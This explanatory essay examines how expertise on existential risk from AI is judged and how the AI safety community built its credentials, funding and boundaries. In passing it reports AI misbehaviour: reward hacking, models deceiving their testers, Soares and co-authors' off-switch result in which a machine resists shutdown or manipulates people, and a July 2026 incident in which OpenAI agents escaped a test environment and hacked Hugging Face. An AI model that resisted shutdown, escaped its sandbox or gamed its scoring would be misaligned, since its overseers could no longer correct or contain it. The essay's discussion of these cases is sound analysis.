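# Who counts as an expert on existential risk from AI, and how self-selected expertise shapes policy advocacy

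## What makes someone an expert, and why is a risk that has never happened a hard case?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm that need not be permanent. Humanity could recover from a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people, for example. Some computer scientists, philosophers, company executives and campaigners believe artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk. Others with similar qualifications think the danger is remote or imaginary. Both groups speak to journalists and legislators as experts. Governments cannot work out the answer themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe.

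People usually establish expertise by doing something well many times, where others can see the results. No AI system has ever caused an existential catastrophe, so nobody can build that kind of record in predicting or preventing one. The main theories of expertise grew out of more ordinary cases, such as courtroom witnesses, hill farming and firefighting.

### Four meanings of "expert"

A person may count as an expert because they have a skill, hold a credential such as a degree or a licence, have made judgements that turned out right, or are recognised as an expert by other people. In a settled trade, someone who meets one of these criteria usually meets the others. A good structural engineer can do the calculations, holds the degree, has designed bridges that are still standing and is respected by other engineers. In newer or more disputed subjects, people often meet some of the criteria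 but not others.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. In his strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. This definition ties expertise to being right, which makes it hard to apply to AI risk. If one researcher thinks extinction by 2100 is likely and another thinks it is next to impossible, at least one of them is badly wrong and so is not an expert in the strong sense on the central question, however much she has read. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the existing evidence thoroughly and knows what the prominent researchers make of it. Many people on both sides of the AI dispute can claim this weaker expertise, but nobody can yet show that they have the stronger kind.

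In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans judge expertise by experience rather than by whether people turn out to be right, and they sort it by what people are able to do. They do so because politicians have to act before scientists agree, and it doesn't help them to learn afterward who the experts were.

Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Collins and Evans's best-known example comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated their hills. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how hill sheep graze and how rainwater moves across the fells, and they had long experience of farming beside the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. Collins and Evans judge that the farmers knew more in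 some respects than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice.

Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss a field competently with its practitioners without being able to do the work. Collins and Evans noticed it first in themselves, since as sociologists they learn enough of a science to question the scientists closely. AIDS activists in San Francisco also acquired it, and researchers let them into the core discussions about treatment only after they had learned the language of the relevant science.

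Having a stake in a question is different from having expertise on it. Collins and Evans imagine London financiers buying the Cumbrian farms just before the accident and keeping the farmers on as managers. The financiers would own the sheep and have a right to be heard about them, but only the farmers would have the expertise. Extinction would give everyone alive a stake of this kind, which is a good argument for a public say in AI policy but doesn't show that the public's estimates are accurate.

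It is less clear what contributory expertise in existential risk would consist of. People can become good at training AI models, testing them, defending computer networks or negotiating treaties through practice, but no one has learned that way to judge whether AI will end in catastrophe.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Suppose a layperson hears two apparent experts contradict each other on a subject where she does not trust her own opinions. Can she have good reason to believe one over the other without becoming an expert herself? The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman thought her situation was daunting but not hopeless, and he examined five kinds of evidence she might use.

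A layperson can try to judge experts by their arguments, but much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the layperson cannot establish whether it is true. She may not understand the vocabulary, or she may understand every word and still have no way to check the claim. She may still be able to follow the exchange between two speakers. If one answers every point and the other leaves the replies unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman is cautious about this evidence, since a practised debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than he is.

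**Agreement by other experts.** Counting heads looks sensible until one imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. Goldman makes the point with probabilities. Let *H* be the disputed claim, *X* the fact that one expert believes it and *Y* the fact that a second expert does. The two beliefs together support *H* in proportion to

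$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not-}H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not-}H)}$$

The left-hand fraction is the weight of one expert's belief, and the right-hand fraction is what the other expert adds. Suppose the first expert would believe *H* 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so her belief triples the odds of *H*. If the second expert would agree with her 80% of the time whether or not *H* is true, the right-hand fraction is one and the product stays at three. If he would agree 80% of the time when she is right but only 40% of the time when she is wrong, the product rises to six. He can add this weight without separate evidence, as long as he looks for flaws in her reasoning and would say so if he found one.

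Goldman warns that people who work in one field are often influenced by the same few colleagues, so a layperson should not assume that their opinions are independent. The philosopher David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this warning is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. But he accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, and this point matters most to someone looking at a long list of signatures.

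Degrees, accreditations and professional ratings are appraisals by third parties. They show that established authorities were satisfied with a person's grasp of the methods and facts those authorities consider fundamental. A credential is therefore about as reliable as the judgement of the people who award it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health professions, where many people had credentials but Dawes's evidence cast serious doubt on their expertise.

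A layperson can often find evidence of an expert's interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. He worries more about biases that a whole research community shares. Its members may habitually overstate their evidence to attract funding, and an outsider who consults several of them will then hear the same overstatement from each.

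A layperson can judge a supposed expert by their track record, because some claims she can't assess now will be easy to check later. Goldman's example is an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether it would happen, but on the day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. A person who keeps getting such claims right evidently has some way of knowing that others lack. Goldman thinks this may be the best evidence of expertise. It also supports the other kinds of evidence. Once a few people have proved themselves, they can train and vouch for others, and then credentials and the number of experts who agree start to count as evidence too.

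*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* disputes even this guarded optimism, arguing that laypeople who compare rival experts do not reliably reach a better justified judgement.

### Two conditions for trusting experience

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to identify where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. They argue that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular, with stable links between the signs a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had a proper chance to learn those links, through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

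Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some of them can tell that an infant has a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, and researchers who interviewed them found signs that were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers don't meet the regularity condition, because market prices already reflect any useful public sign. Long-range political forecasters fail as well. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study, in which highly educated specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at forecasting distant political events. They blame the task more than the specialists, because they consider history at that scale too complex to predict.

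They also warn against treating confidence as a substitute for these conditions. People feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is limited and repetitive, and they convey that confidence to others. A vivid, coherent account can produce this feeling whether it describes how AI destroys humanity or explains why the whole idea is science fiction.

### Rain tomorrow and extinction by 2100

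A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. After a hundred such forecasts, anyone can check whether it rained on about seventy of those days, even without knowing meteorology. The atmosphere is complicated but regular, and the feedback is fast. Still, forecasters predict temperature and rainfall well and hail less well. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise and consider it normal among professionals.

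Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 10% has had no patterns to learn from, because there are no earlier civilisations that built advanced AI for her to study. She will also get no feedback on her estimate for decades, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to get any.

Humanity's survival to 2100 would be weak evidence about which forecaster had judged the risk from AI better. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If no catastrophe happens, the first had given that outcome a probability of 90% and the second 99%, so the evidence favours the second by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Survival would count heavily only against a forecaster who had been nearly certain of catastrophe.

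Human reactions also make the result harder to interpret. Collins and Evans use the term "reflexive historical sciences" for fields that study one-off historical developments whose outcome depends partly on what people do. Their example is global warming, and AI risk fits the description at least as well. If a warning leads governments to act and no catastrophe follows, observers will struggle to tell whether the warning worked or was a false alarm.

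A defender of such estimates could fairly reply that Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas a careful estimate of AI risk rests on explicit argument. But someone still has to assign a probability to each step in the argument, using judgement where there are no data. Statistical formulas often beat human judgement in noisy environments, but they can't replace it here because they need a set of similar cases to work from.

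Goldman's track-record test cannot be applied to a risk that has never happened, and this weakens two of his other four tests. A university can certify that someone understands machine learning, the technique of training AI systems on data, but not that her judgement about extinction is sound, because none of the examiners has proved their own. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence for the same reason, and weaker still if they all absorbed the same few books and essays. Employers and funders are often on the public record, so a layperson can still look for possible conflicts of interest, though a conflict does not show that a claim is false. The layperson can also still consider the arguments, many of which are in plain language that an educated reader can follow. But unlike in the cases Goldman considered, nobody can directly check the decisive premises, such as how systems far more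 capable than today's would behave, so on those premises the specialists are in something like the layperson's position themselves.

All of this applies equally to people who dismiss the risk. Someone who says the chance is one in a million claims at least as exact a knowledge of the future as someone who says it is one in five. Someone who gives no figure can't be accused of false precision, but she tells little to a minister who has to decide whether to act.

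### Trespassing on other people's fields

The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his peace activism, and later championed large doses of vitamin C as medicine. When medical researchers' studies did not find the benefits he promised, he accused the researchers of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling to introduce people who are competent to judge well in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, stress that real experts do this too, not only untrained amateurs. Listeners may find experts harder to discount because their reputations are genuine, even though they earned them in a different field.

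Unlike the field Pauling entered, existential risk from AI has no established group of qualified experts, because the question spans several fields. For a catastrophe to happen by a given route, developers would have to build sufficiently capable systems (a question about computing), technical defences would have to fail (security), companies would have to press ahead despite the danger (largely economics), and governments would have to fail to stop them in time (politics). The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of each step, given the steps before it.

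Because the probabilities are multiplied, expertise in one field does little to narrow the overall estimate. If a computer scientist knew the probability of the computing step exactly, but could place each of the other three only somewhere between 20% and 80%, the product of those three could be anything from 0.8% to 51.2%. Her overall estimate would therefore have a 64-fold spread, despite her perfect knowledge of her own field. An economist or a security specialist would have the same problem. Everyone who states an overall probability is relying partly on judgments outside their own expertise.

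There is one partial exception, which is that a critic can reject a chain of steps by refuting only one of them. A computer scientist who could prove that sufficiently capable systems are impossible would have answered the question without leaving her field. People who take the risk seriously usually reply that there are many routes to catastrophe, so ruling out one leaves others. One point of dispute is therefore whether the sceptic has found a step that every route requires, and specialists can argue about that with some hope of progress.

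Ballantyne concludes that people should be more modest about questions like this. Critics have doubted that fields have such clear borders. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, interprets him as telling people to keep to their own fields and questions who gets to draw the boundaries. The objection is especially strong for AI risk. If people may speak only within a recognised field, nobody may speak about AI risk at all, and those who worked on it early could claim it as their own. A reader commenting on the forum post *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty* suggests a narrower charge, in which Ballantyne is mainly concerned with outsiders who answer another field's questions, not those who ask them. An economist who asks AI researchers why they expect a company to keep running a dangerous system would not be trespassing by this standard.

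A disclaimer may not be enough for experts who answer questions outside their field. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that a court witness who does this has still trespassed, even if she says she is not speaking as an expert. Courts give expert witnesses unusual authority, so the rule may be too strict for a newspaper interview. A legislative hearing is closer to the courtroom, since the committee invited the witness for her expertise.

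Collins and Evans suggest a more constructive answer. Different kinds of contributory expertise can combine, provided that someone has enough interactional expertise to understand each group and represent it honestly to the others. But they argue that scientists outside their own specialism have no more technical authority than any other citizen, whatever their general scientific standing. On this view, a good generalist on AI risk knows what the security engineers and the economists would each accept, and can say which parts of her conclusion come from them and which are her own guess.

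### What can still be tested

Forecasters can also make predictions that can be checked sooner. A person with firm views about the year 2100 usually has expectations about the next two or three years too, such as which tasks AI systems will perform, whether they will evade their developers' controls, and how companies will respond to an accident. Like the eclipse predictions Goldman describes, these claims are hard to assess now but will be easy to check later. Organisers of forecasting tournaments collect and score such predictions.

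Short-range forecasts help to test rival views only where those views predict different things. If the alarmed and the sceptical both expect AI to write better software next year, that improvement favours neither view. Success at short-range forecasting may also not carry over to long-range forecasting. Kahneman and Klein describe financial and intelligence analysts who receive good feedback on near-term questions and become overconfident about distant ones as a result. A poor short-range record is therefore more informative than a good one, because it gives a reason to doubt someone's picture of how AI develops, whereas a good record leaves the largest step, from near-term to distant predictions, untested.

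Some of the claims behind the case for existential risk can be tested by ordinary science. Collins and Evans distinguish subjects where specialists have not yet agreed but can be expected to, given time and experiments, from historical subjects where no agreement is in sight. Whether a particular AI model deceives its testers under stated conditions is a question of the first kind, because other researchers can repeat the experiment. If an expert bases her case on such findings, part of her case could be proved wrong.

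A reader who knows no computer science can still judge some of the reasons an expert gives. Collins and Evans list checks that need only minimal scientific understanding: whether a claim is consistent with itself and with what the same person has said elsewhere, whether it is suspiciously self-serving, and whether the person has made unreliable claims before. Some of these checks become exact when the claims are probabilities. If a forecaster breaks her estimate into steps, a reader can multiply the probabilities and see whether the product matches her total. A forecast can pass these checks and still be wrong, but some errors are easy to spot. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% by 2050 and 3% by 2100 has contradicted herself, because anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100.

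## How did a field of existential risk experts come into being?

In 1960 nobody made a living by studying whether machines might destroy humanity, and the people who raised the possibility were known for other work. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that year that more capable machines were bringing "the dominance of the machine" closer. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes his essay as an early statement of the danger. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described what he called an intelligence explosion. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task, including designing machines, could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the first such machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician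 and science fiction writer, developed Good's idea in a 1993 essay and named human extinction as one possible result.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes all of this early work as speculative, without formal theory or observations behind it. The astronomer Martin Rees took a similar view in *Our Final Century* (2003), where he placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe". Yet in 2012 Rees co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. By then a few people had given the subject a vocabulary, institutions and money.

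### From the fringe to the laboratory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He wanted to build a safe superintelligent machine, and much of his early writing was about what goals it should have. One proposal was that it should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agreed. The institute later stopped trying to build advanced AI and worked on its dangers instead, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had no degree or university post, so his standing depended on convincing readers, many of whom found him online.

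Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, had the credentials Yudkowsky lacked. He published a paper defining existential risk in 2002, and in 2005 he founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected the main arguments, and much of the case for AI risk still rests on two of them. One is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a very capable machine need not have humane aims. The other is that machines with quite different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth into a paperclip factory. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have helped bring in researchers and funding.

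Machine learning was improving quickly by then, and computer scientists began to restate these worries as engineering problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five others, listed five such problems, including "reward hacking", in which a system exploits a loophole in how its designers score it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace several of these problems to scenarios in Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Engineers could now research and publish on the subject without holding any view about extinction. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, and AI developers, through their safety teams, became some of the field's main employers.

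Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in this movement and now criticises it, thinks the AI developers also grew out of it. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres argued that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic drew on the same ideas about superintelligence, and that without those ideas we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI) today. The founders' biographies support a strong influence, but the claim about AGI is hard to check, and computer scientists have discussed machines of human-level intelligence since Alan Turing's time.

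### How someone becomes a recognised expert

No professional body licenses experts on existential risk. A newcomer gains recognition by being selected at a series of stages, and people already in the community make most of those selections.

Many people enter the field through online forums and a short reading list. Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist who has studied the community, said on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*) that recruits tended to come from computer science, mathematics, physics and some philosophy, and that they read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They post research on the forums without peer review and build on each other's work quickly. An unknown person with a good argument can therefore get a hearing within days, but the readers who approve the argument have mostly read the same books as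 its author.

80,000 Hours, a career advice charity that grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good), runs a job board that lists posts by the problem they address. Ahmed noticed that it directed people worried about AI to OpenAI and Anthropic, and later to Microsoft and the British government. Training programmes such as MATS pair newcomers with established researchers. Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours*, a secondary source whose figures deserve some caution, reports that 78% of MATS alumni work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. It also reports that Anthropic pays its research fellows $2,100 a week and hires more than 40% of them full-time.

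Grants let people work on the subject before any employer would pay them to. The Long-Term Future Fund often offered new, unproven applicants about 70% of what they could earn in industry, according to a commenter who quotes its managers' rule on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*. Much of the larger funding came from a few very rich people. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given $196 million for potential risks from AI, though not all of that was for existential risk, and over $14 million to Bostrom's institute. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune in technology, co-founded the Cambridge centre with Rees. Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and grant-making charity.

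Longterm Wiki attributes 80% of 80,000 Hours' funding to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, so one donor funds much of the career advice and many of the jobs it leads to. AI has also displaced other causes among the same donors and their circle. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, describes early effective altruists who joined to fight global poverty and are now far from the movement's centre.

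A job at an AI developer is probably the strongest credential on this route, because such jobs are hard to get and give access to unreleased models. But like a university degree, it certifies technical skill rather than sound judgement about extinction.

### What Ahmed and colleagues found

The most direct study of these arrangements is Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. The researchers began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the field large sums through his Future Fund, and they used the fund's grants to identify who was working on AI safety. Sociologists use "epistemic culture" to mean the habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. The researchers examined those habits in four areas: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting,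 safety research, and prize competitions.

They conclude that several overlapping communities, interested in effective altruism, the far future and existential risk, have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods. Its recruitment and research support each other. A prize competition, for instance, can produce essays on AI risk and draw new people into the subject. Because members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas keep entering public debate from several directions, and listeners may mistake these for independent voices. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study on the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and on the danger of a monoculture. It proposes a code of research standards to make the community's claims easier for outsiders to challenge.

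One reason to read the study with care is that Ahmed is openly critical of the community, although she told Overthink that most of the people she interviewed were very earnest. The study also has no comparison group, because it deliberately leaves out parallel communities, so it can't show whether AI safety researchers are more insular than string theorists, for example, or the AI researchers who criticise them. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue containing the study, told Hendrix that its contributors had peer-reviewed each other's papers, which is itself a closed form of review. Her co-editor Jacob Metcalf added that earlier reviewers elsewhere had objected that papers in the collection were too negative or generalised too much about people. He took those objections as a sign of pressure not to criticise computer science, but they could equally have been fair.

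The description of recruitment, money and forums nonetheless fits what members say about themselves. The community kept growing after Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed along with his exchange in 2022, which suggests that it didn't depend on any single patron. A close-knit community can still be right, though, and the study is not meant to settle whether this community's beliefs about AI are true.

### Drawing the line between safety and ethics

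The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" in 1983 for the ways scientists draw lines between those inside and outside a science. In one of his examples, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall presented science as practical and grounded in observation when he argued against the clergy, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he wanted to set scientists apart from engineers. Gieryn argued that scientists move the line to suit the rival they face, and that authority and money depend on where it falls.

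AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers criticize each other's work. The ethics researchers study harms from systems already in use, such as face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person. Many of them argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from these victims. Safety researchers sometimes answer that calls for justice are too vague for an engineer to implement. Ahmed recalls 80,000 Hours arguing that existential risk needed more resources because almost nobody worked on it, while plenty of people already worked on ethics. That may well have been true when the charity first said it, but Ahmed thinks AI safety is no longer neglected.

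The definition of "AI safety" affects who counts as a safety researcher. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that it covers any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, which would include testing a hiring program for racial bias. But many people in the field define it by catastrophic risk. Their definition excludes someone who does that testing, and she may not be eligible for the field's grants or fellowships. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against drawing a sharp line between the two sorts of harm.

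*Whose Safety?* (2026) follows Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in tracing the safety movement to a second wave of eugenics, through transhumanism and related ideologies. This history may explain why some people distrust the movement, but it's weak evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous. The paper's stronger argument is that developers wrote their own safety frameworks around catastrophic harms and without public deliberation, so harms such as discrimination fall outside the rules on when a company must act. Readers can check this against the frameworks, whatever they think about the history of eugenics.

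Many people refuse to take sides between present harms and long-term risks. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch works on present harms, but in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) it takes long-term risks seriously while rejecting AGI as the sole focus. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites four ways researchers on the two sides deal with each other, ranging from confrontation, through ignoring each other, to deliberate attempts to bridge the divide.

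Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide between safety and ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They scored each paper by its mix of safety and ethics keywords, and each author by their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

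Some of the separation behind the 83.1% figure comes from how authors are scored. An author counts as purely safety only if every one of her papers is purely safety, and the same rule applies to ethics. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author therefore can never have written a paper together, and random shuffling doesn't remove this effect. Roytburg and Miller's other headline result is that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure in the shuffled network is 52.9%. A gap probably does exist, though 51% of authors with two or more papers had a mixed record of safety and ethics work.

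### Whose values are in the definition?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the field from within. When they wrote *Democratising Risk* in 2021, Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. They argue that the field's founders built their own moral views into the concept of existential risk, so that anyone who uses it takes on some of those views, often without noticing.

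They call the founding approach "techno-utopian" and say it rests on three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that exploring ways of living beyond present human biology is valuable. Total utilitarianism holds that the best world is the one with the most total well-being, so creating more happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the distant future.

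These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential "for desirable future development", and he counts reaching technological maturity as part of that potential. Cremer and Kemp point out that if people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years but made no major technological progress, this would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They suspect most people would find that strange.

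The beliefs also affect priorities, because of the enormous numbers involved. One low estimate that Cremer and Kemp cite puts the number of future people at 10<sup>16</sup>, even if humanity never leaves the Earth. If a project reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected number of lives it saves is

$$10^{16}\times 10^{-6}=10^{10}$$

or ten billion, which is more than everyone now alive. Bostrom's estimate for a future of simulated minds spread across space is 10<sup>58</sup>, and with that figure almost any reduction in risk, however small, outweighs almost any present good.

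Few people hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were male. The main research centres were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they object to relying on it alone when the decisions affect everyone and the moral questions are unsettled. They want researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from how bad that would be, and to give the public a say in which risks matter.

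Their argument works better against some claims than others. A person can oppose the deaths of eight billion people without being a longtermist. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be 80 million living people, and governments spend heavily to prevent much smaller losses. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight people, and the case for making AI risk a global priority would depend almost entirely on future generations. How much the founders' values matter therefore depends on the probability of extinction, which nobody has been able to establish.

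### Has the field outgrown its origins?

Defenders of the field often say that every new science starts with amateurs, speculation and a few patrons. AI research itself did. Ahmed cites a history in which John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" partly to win money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Burden and colleagues describe AI safety as speculation that matured into an academic discipline, and the experimental work since 2014 partly supports their account. According to *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference paper by sociologists, researchers now use experiments to make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible, for example by provoking a small-scale version of the behaviour they fear. But phrenology also began with enthusiasts and followers, and it never became a science, so the comparison only shows that critics shouldn't dismiss the field for being young. The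 experiments are much better evidence, but they show how particular models behave under test and bear only indirectly on the chance of extinction.

Another common reply is that arguments should be judged on their merits, whoever makes them. This is clearly right for some of the field's work. Burden and colleagues describe a result by Nate Soares and co-authors about a machine that pursues whatever its designers score highly, and that has an off switch. If being switched off scores too low, the machine has reason to resist. If it scores too high, the machine has reason to make people press the switch. Scoring being switched off and staying on exactly equally causes other problems. Anyone with some mathematics can check this reasoning, and Yudkowsky's lack of a degree or Musk's donations have no bearing on it. But the reasoning doesn't show that future AI systems will behave like this machine.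 Burden and colleagues note that people don't, and think it unclear whether very intelligent machines would. When people assert uncertain premises like this one, it is reasonable to ask who trained them and who pays them.

The reply also misses Cremer and Kemp's main point, which is about what the definition contains. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) make a related criticism in *AI going rogue?*. They review the unstated assumptions behind arguments that AI poses an existential risk, and would rather researchers studied how people build AI into society than the worst conceivable outcome.

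Defenders also say that the field has diversified, which is true of its subject matter. *From paperclips to bombs* used a text classifier to track which risks the community discussed online, and found a clear shift toward more tangible risks after ChatGPT's release. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition to the standard views than expected, though many still thought the main threat was a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. The sample is small, and the organisation that published the interviews is part of the field.

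There is less evidence that the people or the moral assumptions have changed. The analysis of online discussion found that most writers covered the whole range of risks, so the shift in topics came largely from the community rebalancing its attention rather than splitting into rival camps. The writers deserve credit for responding to events, but this isn't the diversity Cremer and Kemp asked for. In the 2024 version of their paper, they acknowledged that the field had become larger and more varied but still found no coherent alternative to the founding approach. Surveying people entering the field every few years about their funders, education and moral views would show whether that is changing.

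## Does building AI make someone an expert on whether it will cause a catastrophe?

Critics of the AI safety community can point out that its founders were a philosopher and a self-taught writer, and that neither had built an advanced AI system. They can't say this about Geoffrey Hinton. He is a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, and he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. In September 2026, when current and former staff of AI developers were giving similar warnings, the US senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's Newsnight that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves were saying this. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, reports the remark as an example of poor reasoning. Sanders's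 argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who build AI systems know those systems best.
2. Knowing the systems is most of what someone needs in order to forecast whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
3. Many of the builders are alarmed.
4. So outsiders should be alarmed too.

### What builders know

The first premise is mostly true. Employees of an AI developer use its models before the public does, see test results that the company may never publish, and often hear about failures early. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* mentions OpenAI's announcement that it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. Most outside researchers could not examine that model, so they had to rely on the company's account of how serious the problem was.

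But the people who build AI aren't always the first to learn of its failures. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, along with some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to Singal, OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it.

People who build AI also know very different things. An engineer who makes training runs cheaper may never have tested a model for deception. Hinton left Google in 2023, so he probably has no routine access to unreleased models. He deeply understands how neural networks learn, but he has published most of what he knows about the subject, so other computer scientists can read his work and disagree with him.

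An outsider can ask whether a warning relies on anything only an insider would know. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, how AI could wipe out humanity, he pointed to the OpenAI hacking episode. Ball complains that he himself could have made up the same story without inside knowledge. That is a fair criticism of the answer, though Coxon may know more than he said on television.

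### Why knowing the systems isn't enough

The second premise is much weaker. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill attacks it in his blog post *Fool's Expertise* (2026). The post discusses a podcast interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein kept asking Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, how he could disagree with pioneers like Hinton. Cantrill thinks Huang should have answered that Hinton's claims go far beyond his field. Ballantyne calls this epistemic trespassing. Catastrophes usually have causes in several fields, which is why, Cantrill notes, the US National Transportation Safety Board sends a team of varied specialists to investigate an accident.

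The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, makes a similar point. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* summarises his argument that most alarmed insiders know very little about the areas where they expect a catastrophe. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic should therefore ask virologists how hard it is to make a virus, and someone who fears a nuclear launch should ask the people who guard the weapons.

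Cantrill recommends a study of extinction risk that took this approach, by RAND, a US research organisation. Its researchers spoke to eleven RAND experts: six on biotechnology, two on nuclear weapons, two on risk analysis and one on climate change. They deliberately consulted no AI experts, to avoid predicting how AI would develop. Instead, they asked what an AI system would need to be able to do to cause extinction by a given route.

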